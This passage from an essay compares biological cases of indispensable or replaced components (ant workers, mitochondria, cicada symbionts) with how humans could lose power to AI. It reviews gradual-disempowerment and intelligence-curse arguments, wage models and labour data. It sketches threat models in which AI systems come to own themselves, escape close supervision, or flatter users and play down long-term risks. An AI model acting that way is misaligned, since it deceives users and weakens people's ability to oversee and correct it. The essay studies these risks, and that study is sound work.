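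Workers do not seem to prevail everywhere. *Life history, nest longevity, sex ratio, and nest architecture* estimates, from only 14 nests, that the fungus-growing ant *Mycetosoritis hartmanni* invests about equally in the two sexes. Bumblebees usually invest more in males. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* cites a median investment of 32% in new queens across 11 populations of seven species. The timing of reproduction may explain part of this male bias, since bumblebee colonies last only a year.

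Helanterä and Ratnieks (2009), in *Sex allocation conflict in insect societies*, suggest that the conflict between queens and workers over sex allocation will often remain unresolved, because both have ways to influence it. Workers are incompletely subordinated in that they have almost entirely given up founding colonies but still influence what kind of young the colony produces.

### Position, information and shared interests

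Relatedness predicts what each side would gain, but not which side can get it. Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks (2003), in *Reproductive conflicts in social animals*, therefore treat power separately, defining it as the ability to act in a conflict over reproduction. Power depends partly on a species' biology, such as whether mothers lay eggs or bear live young, because other members of the group can eat an egg but cannot reach an embryo inside its mother.

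In an ant colony, power depends heavily on position. The queen stores sperm and can determine an egg's sex by releasing or withholding it. The workers then have control of the egg, as well as the food. A larva can sometimes evade their control. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into dwarf queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens raised but only 22% of those that head colonies.

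Beekman and colleagues also stress the quality of each side's information. Workers can probably tell when a daughter has replaced the old queen. They have more trouble telling how many males a queen mated with, because she mated before they were born and they can only judge from how varied their nestmates are. In Meunier and colleagues' data, differences in workers' relatedness accounted for about 30% of the variation when they came from queen replacement and about 14% when they came from mating. With only seven species, this gap could easily be due to chance.

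Workers are less successful at having sons of their own. Workers' sons make up most of the males in fewer than 10% of the species that Hammond and Keller surveyed. One reason is probably that workers in a colony with one queen share an interest in raising more sisters, but each worker that lays eggs competes with the other workers. A group gets more power from doing necessary work when its members gain from using that power in the same way.

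### Mitochondrial genes that stop pollen

Plants inherit mitochondria almost entirely from the parent that produces the seed, so pollen rarely passes on a mitochondrial gene. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 seeds on other plants. If a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen and the saved resources go into ten more seeds, the plant's mitochondria get into 110 seeds instead of 100, so the mutation spreads. A nuclear gene has an even chance of getting into each seed the plant produces or fathers, so the mutation reduces its average from 100 seeds to 55.

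Botanists call this cytoplasmic male sterility and have found it in well over 100 plant species. In wild thyme in southern France, plants without working pollen often outnumber those with it. The mutations usually arise when pieces of mitochondrial DNA join up in a new order, so even a small genome can produce them. Selection then favours nuclear genes that restore pollen. Many of these encode proteins that enter the mitochondria and block or cut up the RNA of the gene that causes sterility. The nucleus can evolve a defence against each mutation, but new ones will sometimes arise in the mitochondria, which the plant needs to survive.

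### Why organelles keep some of their genes

The mitochondria could not influence pollen in this way if all their genes had moved to the nucleus. Some genes may have stayed because they encode proteins that repel water. Such proteins are hard to import into the mitochondria and may end up in the wrong compartment if the cell makes them elsewhere, according to *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*.

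The other explanation, local control, comes from the biochemist John Allen. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along a chain of proteins. If the proteins are out of proportion, electrons leak and damage the organelle. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* gives the example of a plant cell with about 100 chloroplasts, one of which is short of a protein. If the gene were in the nucleus, the cell could make more of the protein only for all 100. A chloroplast with its own copy of the gene can correct the shortage alone.

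These explanations can both be right. Konstantinos Giannakis and colleagues compared organelle genomes from across the eukaryotes in 2022 and found that the same features helped predict which genes had stayed in mitochondria and in chloroplasts. Genes were more likely to stay if their proteins repelled water, and if their DNA contained more of the letters G and C, which make it more stable. *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model* extends this finding to younger partnerships, including the nitroplast, a former bacterium that captures nitrogen inside a marine alga. Such comparisons are better at showing which genes tend to stay than at showing why.

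An organelle can keep genes without having power over the cell. If Allen is right, the cell also benefits when a chloroplast adjusts its own proteins, so the two are not in conflict. The pollen mutations are better evidence of power because they benefit the mitochondrial genes and harm the nuclear genes. But both cases depend on the cell needing the organelle. The mitochondria of some parasites keep only three protein-coding genes, and other species have lost their mitochondrial DNA altogether, according to *Connecting Species-Specific Extents of Genome Reduction in Mitochondria and Plastids*. The gut parasite *Giardia*, for example, has no mitochondrial DNA. It releases energy without using oxygen, so it doesn't need the proteins that mitochondrial genes normally encode.

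The insects and organelles support the general claim that a component keeps influence over a collective as long as the collective needs its work and the component can withhold or redirect that work. This can happen without intent if selection favours variants that change the work to their own advantage.

### Votes for workers and soldiers

Rulers have needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because those states needed them.

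A slightly different explanation for the spread of voting rights is the best known in economics. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites shared power because they feared revolution. Temporary concessions would not have been enough, since elites could have withdrawn them once the unrest had passed, but giving people the vote made the elites' promises credible. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 nearly doubled the electorate after a period of mass protest, and public services grew in the following decades. The share of ten-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

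Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this explanation in 2014 with data from Europe between 1820 and 1938. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which presumably made their own rulers more nervous. This is fairly good evidence that fear of revolt mattered, but it supports only part of Duvenaud's argument, because people without jobs can also riot. Workers are a greater threat if they can also stop the mines and railways, but the study does not separate the threat of strikes from the threat of riots.

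Wars provide more direct evidence that rulers make concessions to people they need. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raising mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. They think this happened because governments that had conscripted ordinary men faced demands to make the rich contribute too. Britain nearly tripled its electorate in 1918, giving the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Other pressures contributed, including decades of campaigning for women's votes.

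Necessary work does not always bring power, however. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, many peasants in western Europe gained better terms, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants to the land. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained in 2011 how scarcity can lead to either outcome. Scarcity makes each worker more valuable, which gives employers more reason to use force, but it also gives workers more places to escape to.

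Foreigners make up close to 90% of residents in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They do most of the work and cannot vote. Employers can easily replace any one worker, and strikers risk deportation. Citizens do much less of the work in private firms but have far more rights. Both countries fit the second half of the biological claim, since the workers are necessary but cannot safely withhold their work. The two countries also show that law can give power to people whose work is less necessary.

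### Oil states and the intelligence curse

A government that lives on oil revenue needs taxpayers less, so oil states are a rough test of what might happen if AI supplied most of a government's income. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross gave three likely reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say, and they can afford larger security forces. Oil wealth also may not bring the education and skilled jobs that usually help people to organise.

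Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, because oil states might have been autocratic for reasons that predated the oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose, and some became more democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's political effect had changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry and began to receive most of the money. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had made a transition to democracy less likely since about 1980.

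Their explanation is plausible, because revenue that goes to foreign companies does not free a ruler from needing taxes. But it concerns how long autocracies last, and there is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. Venezuela became less democratic under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, but it had been a democracy with large oil revenues for about 40 years before that.

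In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI. If companies and governments can get their income from AI that does people's work, they will have less reason to invest in people's education, health and freedom, because investing in more AI will bring a higher return. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the people who lose out. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring beginners first and then replace more senior staff.

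Oil is an imperfect guide to this. An oil state still needs soldiers, police and officials, and capable AI could replace many of them, so AI's effect might be stronger. But most oil states that remain autocracies were autocracies before the oil money arrived. Many of the countries that lead in AI have had elections and independent courts for generations, although China, one of the most important, has not. For the democracies, Norway may be a better comparison than Saudi Arabia.

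### The case against gradual disempowerment

Pensioners do little paid work, but they are among the most influential voters in many countries. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Shareholders receive dividends and elect company directors without working for the company. Neither group could harm the economy much by going on strike. They have power because the law gives them votes or property and other people respect the law.

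In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people would still own the companies, land and computers even if no human earned a wage. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition from newly built AI systems might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson also doubts that competition would lead AI systems to own property, since investors can let AI manage their wealth without giving up ownership.

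Davidson makes a similar point about culture. Even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people with money still choose what to pay for. Those who fall for harmful products will visibly do badly, and others can copy the people who do well.

Davidson is most sceptical that the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people would run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest and did as they were told, the systems would warn them before they lost control. There would be few enough leaders to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power while AI does what its developers intend.

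Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, so AI that reliably served their interests might give them more effective control over events. If the process is gradual, people will understand it better later and will have AI to help them respond.

Jedlička draws on sociology to argue that people will react to AI well before it can replace them. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause strikes, political movements or conflict between states, whether or not it is correct. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity". Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide decline in human power less likely.

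This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is little help in predicting who would win the conflicts. Some of the social mechanisms that Jedlička lists, such as people's attachment to AI companions and the difficulty of abandoning a technology, could also speed up disempowerment.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Davidson accepts much of the argument, including that people who own little would lose their influence if their work became unnecessary and that states would then have less reason to serve them. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of household-held shares. Property would therefore protect a minority, and everyone else would depend on taxes and on a government willing to share the revenue. The main disagreement is about whether the process would end with a small group of people in power.

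Beren Millidge argues in a 2025 essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, that owning capital might not keep humans in power. Owners who do not understand their assets depend on those who manage them, and AI would manage nearly everything. Millidge compares these owners with Europe's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial era with most of the wealth and gradually lost their position to the people who ran the new industries. Duvenaud used the same example in the interview with Wiblin and added that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

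These examples show that legal ownership does not guarantee lasting control. But British landowners took more than a century to lose their dominance, and many profited from the coal under their land and the railways that crossed it. They also lost their dominance to people who could own property and vote, which AI systems cannot do at present. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. They also expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise it closely. Davidson answers that other AI systems could supervise it, so the disagreement is largely about whether those systems would be trustworthy.

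Pensioners are a weaker counterexample than they seem. Most of them used to work, most workers expect to become pensioners, and the two groups belong to the same families. A government that abandoned pensioners would also anger the workers it depends on. If hardly anyone worked, there would be too few workers to protect everyone else. No large society has been in that position, so we cannot tell from today's pensioners whether votes alone would protect people.

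Duvenaud expects voting and protest to become less secure. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments might restrict protest to keep order. People sharing a fixed budget of state payments would also have reason to oppose one another's claims. Wiblin pointed out that people would be losing political power just when they had the most time and help to use it. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down because people had that time and help. The outcome would depend partly on whether soldiers and police could still refuse orders.

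Davidson's notes also set out the most convincing opposing case Davidson could construct. In this scenario, about 20 companies and several groups of countries compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. Many people prefer it to honest AI and come to believe that AI systems should be free to pursue their own goals. The people who object start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Davidson found this case more persuasive than expected. It does not require AI to seek power, but it does require AI to be somewhat misaligned and people to fail to correct it for many years.

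### Proposals for preserving human influence

Some proposals aim to keep people's work valuable. Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs, a company that plans to let people train and own AI models of their expertise. Such models could give workers something to sell for longer, but they would stop helping if general AI systems became better than the experts. The founders have a commercial interest in the idea.

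Other proposals would give people an income that does not depend on work, such as a share of the taxes on AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. The dividend has survived, probably because voters like it, but a legal right to income is not secure unless its supporters have the political power to defend it.

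Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic leverage. Duvenaud told Wiblin about plans for an index to track how much influence people are losing. An index would not restore influence by itself, but it might show people that they were losing power while they could still act.

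Sahoo proposes constitutionally protecting the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term harm, and requiring people to deliberate over some important decisions even if AI could make them faster. Sahoo's simulation assumes there is a point of no return. Weaker measures, such as a right to contest AI decisions, delayed that point from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. Both proposals are sensible, though a state that slowed its decisions would need some assurance that its rivals would not gain from it.

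The power that comes from necessary work is a partial match under the test for counterparts, not a close one. The losses match, because a worker ant that lost access to the brood and a citizen whom the state no longer needed would both lose control over what the collective does. The causes match less well, because a worker's influence over the sex ratio comes entirely from her work with the brood, whereas people also get influence from votes, property and the threat of revolt.

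The grade is based on evidence from oil states. Haber and Menaldo found no general pattern of democracies weakening as oil revenue replaced taxes, which suggests that citizens' influence doesn't depend only on the state's need for them. The biological comparison fits autocracies better, because citizens there have few legal rights and oil money seems to have helped rulers stay in power since the 1970s.

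## What happens to components that are no longer needed

A mitochondrion has little independence, but a human cell cannot live without it, so the cell keeps supplying it with proteins and passing it on. Sterile ant workers are in a similar position. The fear about AI is that people would stop being necessary, so components that stayed indispensable are a poor guide to it. A closer comparison is the rarer cases in which something else took over a component's work and the component disappeared.

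### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Many microbes that live with little oxygen have shrunken mitochondria, some of which release no usable energy. Most still assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need. Biologists found remnants of mitochondria in all of the microbes, including *Giardia*, that they had once thought had none. By the early 2010s most biologists believed that no eukaryote could do without mitochondria.

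*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) describes *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, which showed that a eukaryotic cell can live without mitochondria. The researchers found no genes for the proteins that import other proteins into mitochondria, or for the mitochondrial system that assembles iron-sulfur clusters. The same methods did find the genes for other standard parts of a eukaryotic cell, so the search was probably not at fault. The genome also contained genes for SUF, a bacterial system for assembling the clusters, which an ancestor had acquired from another microbe. When the researchers put SUF proteins into other species' cells, the proteins stayed in the main body of the cell, outside any organelle.

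*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports that two relatives of *Monocercomonoides* also lack mitochondria, which suggests that the loss happened about 100 million years ago. A free-living relative, *Paratrimastix*, has both the SUF system and a reduced mitochondrion, so the substitute evidently came before the loss. In such relatives, the mitochondrion's only essential job seems to be helping to regenerate the amino acid methionine. *Monocercomonoides* and its close relatives no longer regenerate methionine, perhaps because they live inside animals, and losing this process may have removed the last reason to keep the organelle.

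A single function can be enough to preserve an organelle. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has a mitochondrial remnant that releases no energy and probably assembles no iron-sulphur clusters, but it makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts. Complete losses of mitochondria are very rare. Losses of plastids, the group of organelles that includes chloroplasts, also seem to be rare, and Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only two well-documented cases. In one, the parasite *Cryptosporidium* came to rely on its host's metabolism instead.

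### Cicadas that replaced a bacterium with a fungus

Cicadas feed on sap that lacks many nutrients, and most depend on two bacteria to make the missing ones. *Sulcia* makes most of the essential amino acids, while *Hodgkinia* makes two others and some vitamins. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama et al., 2018) covers 24 Japanese cicada species. All 24 had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead.

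Fluorescent probes showed the fungus in developing eggs, so mothers pass it to their young. The genome of one such fungus contains genes for making almost all amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to replace what *Hodgkinia* supplied. The fungi's closest relatives are parasites of cicadas. The family trees indicate that cicadas lost *Hodgkinia* at least three times.

*Hodgkinia* may have been easy to replace because it had deteriorated. In some cicadas its genome has broken into dozens of small circles with only a few genes each, and endosymbionts like this have almost no way to regain lost genes. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect symbioses, describes similar replacements by "healthier" partners in other sap-feeding insects. *Hodgkinia* had itself replaced an older bacterium. But the cicada survey does not show whether the fungus displaced *Hodgkinia* or colonized the cicadas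 as *Hodgkinia* failed.

The fungi may be losing their independence in turn. Most of them would not grow outside the insect. The one that did came from *Meimuna opalifera*, and Matsuura and colleagues suggest that this partnership is at an early stage.

### Ants that lost their workers

Every known ant species that has lost its workers lives as a parasite in other ants' colonies, where the host's workers raise its young. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) reports that such lineages have evolved more than a dozen times. In the genus *Myrmoxenus* alone, species lost their workers at least three times, according to *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding* (Heinze, Buschinger and colleagues, 2015). *Myrmoxenus* queens typically invade a nest, throttle its queen and use her workers.

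The change can begin with a single mutation. Trible and colleagues discovered winged, queen-like mutants in laboratory colonies of the clonal raider ant, a species that normally has no queens. The mutants laid about twice as many eggs as normal ants but foraged less. In mixed colonies, mutant scouts started an average of 1.5 raids for food, compared with 6.75 for normal scouts.

All of the mutants survived to adulthood when they made up 10% or less of the pupae in a colony, but only about half survived when they made up more than 50%. The model in *Hybridization enables the fixation of selfish queen genotypes in eusocial colonies* also suggests that queens can readily evolve to stop producing workers if they can exploit an outside supply.

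Other abilities decay after the workers have gone. Ants rely heavily on smell to recognise nestmates and coordinate work. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* (Schrader, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports 263 smell-receptor genes in one parasitic leaf-cutting ant and 467 in its host.

### The conditions for replacement

In all three cases, a substitute came from outside the lineage: bacterial genes, a fungus, or another species' workers. The substitute and changes in the organism's way of life together left the old component with no essential work to withhold, and selection no longer preserved it.

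A component is easier to replace if it has already declined, but this decline is not necessary. The mitochondrion and *Hodgkinia* had already lost most of their functions, whereas the ancestors of parasitic ants had working colonies. A component can also remain for a time after a substitute appears, as the organelle in *Paratrimastix* has. Similarly, people could keep their jobs for some time after AI learns to do most of the work.

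The replacement of workers in parasitic ants is limited because the parasites need host species that still have workers. AI could replace humans without this limit if it could also build and maintain the machines it runs on.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to doubt that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Under this principle, people can benefit from trade even with a partner that is better at everything, if they do the work where they are least far behind.

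Suppose an AI system costs $10 an hour to run, and in that hour can write either 20 contracts or 10 lesson plans. A person can write one contract or one lesson plan in an hour. Each lesson plan the person writes frees enough of the AI system's time to write two more contracts, so it makes sense for the person to write lesson plans. But the AI system can write a lesson plan for $1, so nobody will pay the person much more than $1 an hour. Someone working 40 hours a week would earn about $40, which isn't enough to live on if living costs $120 a week.

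The principle therefore explains why people may still have work, but not whether it will pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses to make this point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most purposes their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

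*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. If only people did some kinds of bottleneck work, they would hold back the rest of the economy, so computers would eventually be used for every kind. People could still do such work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work might remain entirely human.

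In this model, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to do all human work. If computers supply another 100 units, labour receives half of all income. If they supply 9,900, labour receives 1%, even though wages have not changed. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero, and writes that "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working.

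Total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, people could earn more by setting up a separate economy without AI and working for one another as they do now. This argument fails if people also need something scarce, such as land or energy, because the separate economy would have to compete with AI companies for it. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. Even if it did not, wages and the income from land and other scarce resources would together be no lower than before. People who own little and depend on wages are therefore most at risk.

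In our example, the person earning $1 an hour could farm and trade instead if there were affordable land and other people to trade with. Without those, wages could stay below the cost of living. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this is a real possibility. Most economists have been more optimistic because wages rose through two centuries of automation. But those earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do, so the historical record is weaker evidence about machines that could do them all.

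### Reasons wages might hold up

Partial automation can raise wages. Suppose a clinic visit takes an hour of paperwork and an hour of nursing, each costing $30. If AI does the paperwork for $1, patients who were willing to pay $60 for the visit could pay up to $59 for the nursing. Nurses' pay would probably rise, though by less if many former clerks retrained as nurses. If AI could also do the nursing for $1, the gain would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar path, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

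Slow adoption of automation could give people more time to adjust. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of computing power slows automation, total wages rise steadily and workers can move between tasks gradually. If computing power is plentiful and each advance in software spreads immediately, some workers' pay could drop suddenly.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that new kinds of human work have so far appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) write that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers may need to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

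People may also keep paying for human company and care. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, identifies the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. This sector consists of services that people value partly because a person provides them. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if AI were good enough by comparison, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

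That objection is strong for medicine but weaker for friendship, sport or live music, where people may be paying partly for the involvement of a human. In such cases the cost of an AI substitute does not limit human pay, because the substitute is a different product. But customers need money, and if most income went to the owners of computers, everyone else's wages would depend heavily on what those owners chose to buy.

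People who have studied the same model disagree about the result. On the economics site Empiricrafting, one podcast host gave a 71% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, while the other host gave no number.

### Jobs and pay so far

American labour's share of income has fallen to a record low, as Restrepo's model would predict, but much of the fall came before current AI. More recent evidence about jobs is also hard to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

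The shortfall seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the earlier payroll study, which found that employment fell among young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the report. Interest rates rose sharply in the year before April 2023, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that rise, so the timing does not separate their effects. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace.

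In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use the AI model Claude. They found that after 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, compared with the others, but they found no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

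The effect was largest among low-paid workers, and top earners had no significant loss. This is a little surprising if AI is the cause, because well-paid office workers also use it heavily. Low-paid Americans got unusually large raises during the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, and their study is an early one, since the change is still under way.

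These studies give some reason to think AI is already reducing opportunities or pay for certain workers. They do not show that the economy needs people much less overall; it has gained about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023.

Policy could also affect the demand for workers. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as care and education. He prefers this to relying on cash payments, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them.

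### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Restrepo's long-run economy is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well on investments or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

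In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to meet their basic needs. Businesses might outbid people for land and energy, and stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on because serving AI systems would be more profitable. Some things, such as entertainment made by AI, could still be cheap even if people couldn't afford a home.

The biological replacements resemble absolute disempowerment much more closely than relative disempowerment. *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after they stopped being useful, and cicadas with the fungus have no *Hodgkinia* left. Natural selection does not preserve a component because of what it did in the past. People can be secure without being useful if they own property or others are willing to support them, as most societies support people who are too old or ill to work. Relative disempowerment would require such arrangements on a far larger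 scale, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing power. Whether people could defend these arrangements without economic leverage is a political question.

Replacement is a partial match under the test for counterparts. The causes match, because a substitute takes over the work of a component or a person and removes the reason to support them. The losses would match only in absolute disempowerment, where people lose the means to survive. A person who loses a job to AI today loses income and perhaps some influence, but can usually find other work or get help from family or the state.

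## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary unit

Natural selection acts on a cicada together with the microbes it inherited from its mother, so cicadas with a better set of microbes leave more young. If people and AI systems came to reproduce as a unit, selection could act on them together in the same way and would shape the people to suit the whole. A few biologists think this could happen. Their proposals build on an older dispute about whether human societies are already such units.

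### The dispute over human societies

In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled part way through a transition from individual to group. People depend on their groups and have evolved to cooperate within them. But human groups are genetically mixed, and a group that splits does not reliably produce groups like itself.

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath measured this mixing in 2009. They found that differences between neighbouring countries accounted for only about 0.5% of genetic variation, but about 8% of variation in beliefs and values. Selection among human groups therefore has much more variation to act on in culture than in genes. Even 8% is below the level needed in the worked example of cooperators and cheats, where cooperation spread only if more than 15% of the variation lay between groups.

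Yohay Carmel went further in *Human societal development: is it an evolutionary transition in individuality?* (2023), proposing that human society is now going through such a transition, driven by culture and technology. Carmel used archaeological and historical records from the past 12,000 years to track the size of societies, how easily people could live outside them, and how specialised people were. The largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. By the time of the Mesopotamian city-states, specialisation was complex and hardly anyone could leave their society.

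In Carmel and colleagues' summary, the economist Lisa Krall treats the invention of farming as an evolutionary transition and compares human farming societies with those of farming insects. Krall calls the result an "economic superorganism" and asks whether human culture is strong enough to control it. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about AI, but their argument does not depend on the economy being an organism.

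Carmel's measures show that societies have become larger and harder to leave. They do not show that societies reproduce, and that is the weakness Daniel McShea concentrated on in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023):

- A cell belongs to one body, but a person can belong to a family, a firm, a church and a country, whose memberships cut across one another. Human societies therefore lack the neat nesting of cells within bodies.
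- Selection can favour things that last, things that grow or things that reproduce. McShea argues that only selection for reproduction builds complex adaptations, and human societies mostly last or grow.
- People specialise mainly in what they do, and they can usually change, as when a soldier becomes a baker.
- Components of a larger individual tend to become simpler, and McShea sees little evidence that people have.

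AI could weaken the last of these reasons if people stopped learning skills that machines supply. It would weaken the argument about reproduction only if it gave organisations a way to produce offspring, which it might do, according to some newer proposals.

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 how fast selection among human groups could work, using ethnographers' records from New Guinea. Warfare there often broke up small groups and scattered the survivors, and between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared per generation. At those rates, a custom that helped groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its alternative. Firms and governments have changed their methods far faster, so the death and replacement of groups cannot be the main reason they change.

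### AI that children inherit from their parents

Rainey agrees that people are very unlikely to form anything like a beehive. One society may expand at another's expense, as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, without either society producing offspring societies. A government could in theory assign people to groups, forbid them to have children with outsiders, divide the successful groups in two and disband the rest. Selection would then act on the groups, but individuals would gain by breaking the rules, so group selection would last only while someone enforced them.

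A pair of one person and one AI system would be much easier to turn into an evolutionary unit, because people already reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. Pairs would then differ from one another, produce offspring pairs and pass on their traits, without anyone having to put AI into the human genome. Parents already do something similar when they give a child an old phone with their apps and subscriptions on it.

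The device would need its owner from the start, but the owner could at first manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people more dependent, which would make the outside rule matter less. Inheriting AI from one parent might work better than inheriting it from both, for the same reason that most species inherit mitochondria from one parent. Rainey also worries that a state or religious group could alter what parents pass on, to steer the next generation towards its own goals.

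Rainey accepts that a hammer can also affect its owner's survival and that hammer designs evolve. But unlike a hammer, AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, which could tie user and AI together much faster.

Selection on such pairs would still be slow. Suppose 1% of people have a type of AI that leads them to raise 10% more children than others, and all their children inherit it. The ratio of these pairs to the rest grows by 10% each generation, so they need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, to become half the population. Genetic change could be slower still. *Pan-Evo* suggests that reliance on AI might remove the advantage of some brain functions that use a lot of energy, but estimates that the change could take thousands of generations, because the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive.

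Rainey's scheme is logically sound, but it requires people to keep AI stable for far longer than they ever have. Selection could favour human-AI pairs with a particular type of AI only if that type remained recognisable through dozens of human generations, and AI products change within months. A company that sent every device the same update would also erase most of the differences between families.

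### Three routes to a combined unit

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey sets out three ways humans and AI might combine, which differ in what reproduces. "Autogenic" refers to a component that comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people, rather than from outside, as the ancestors of mitochondria did.

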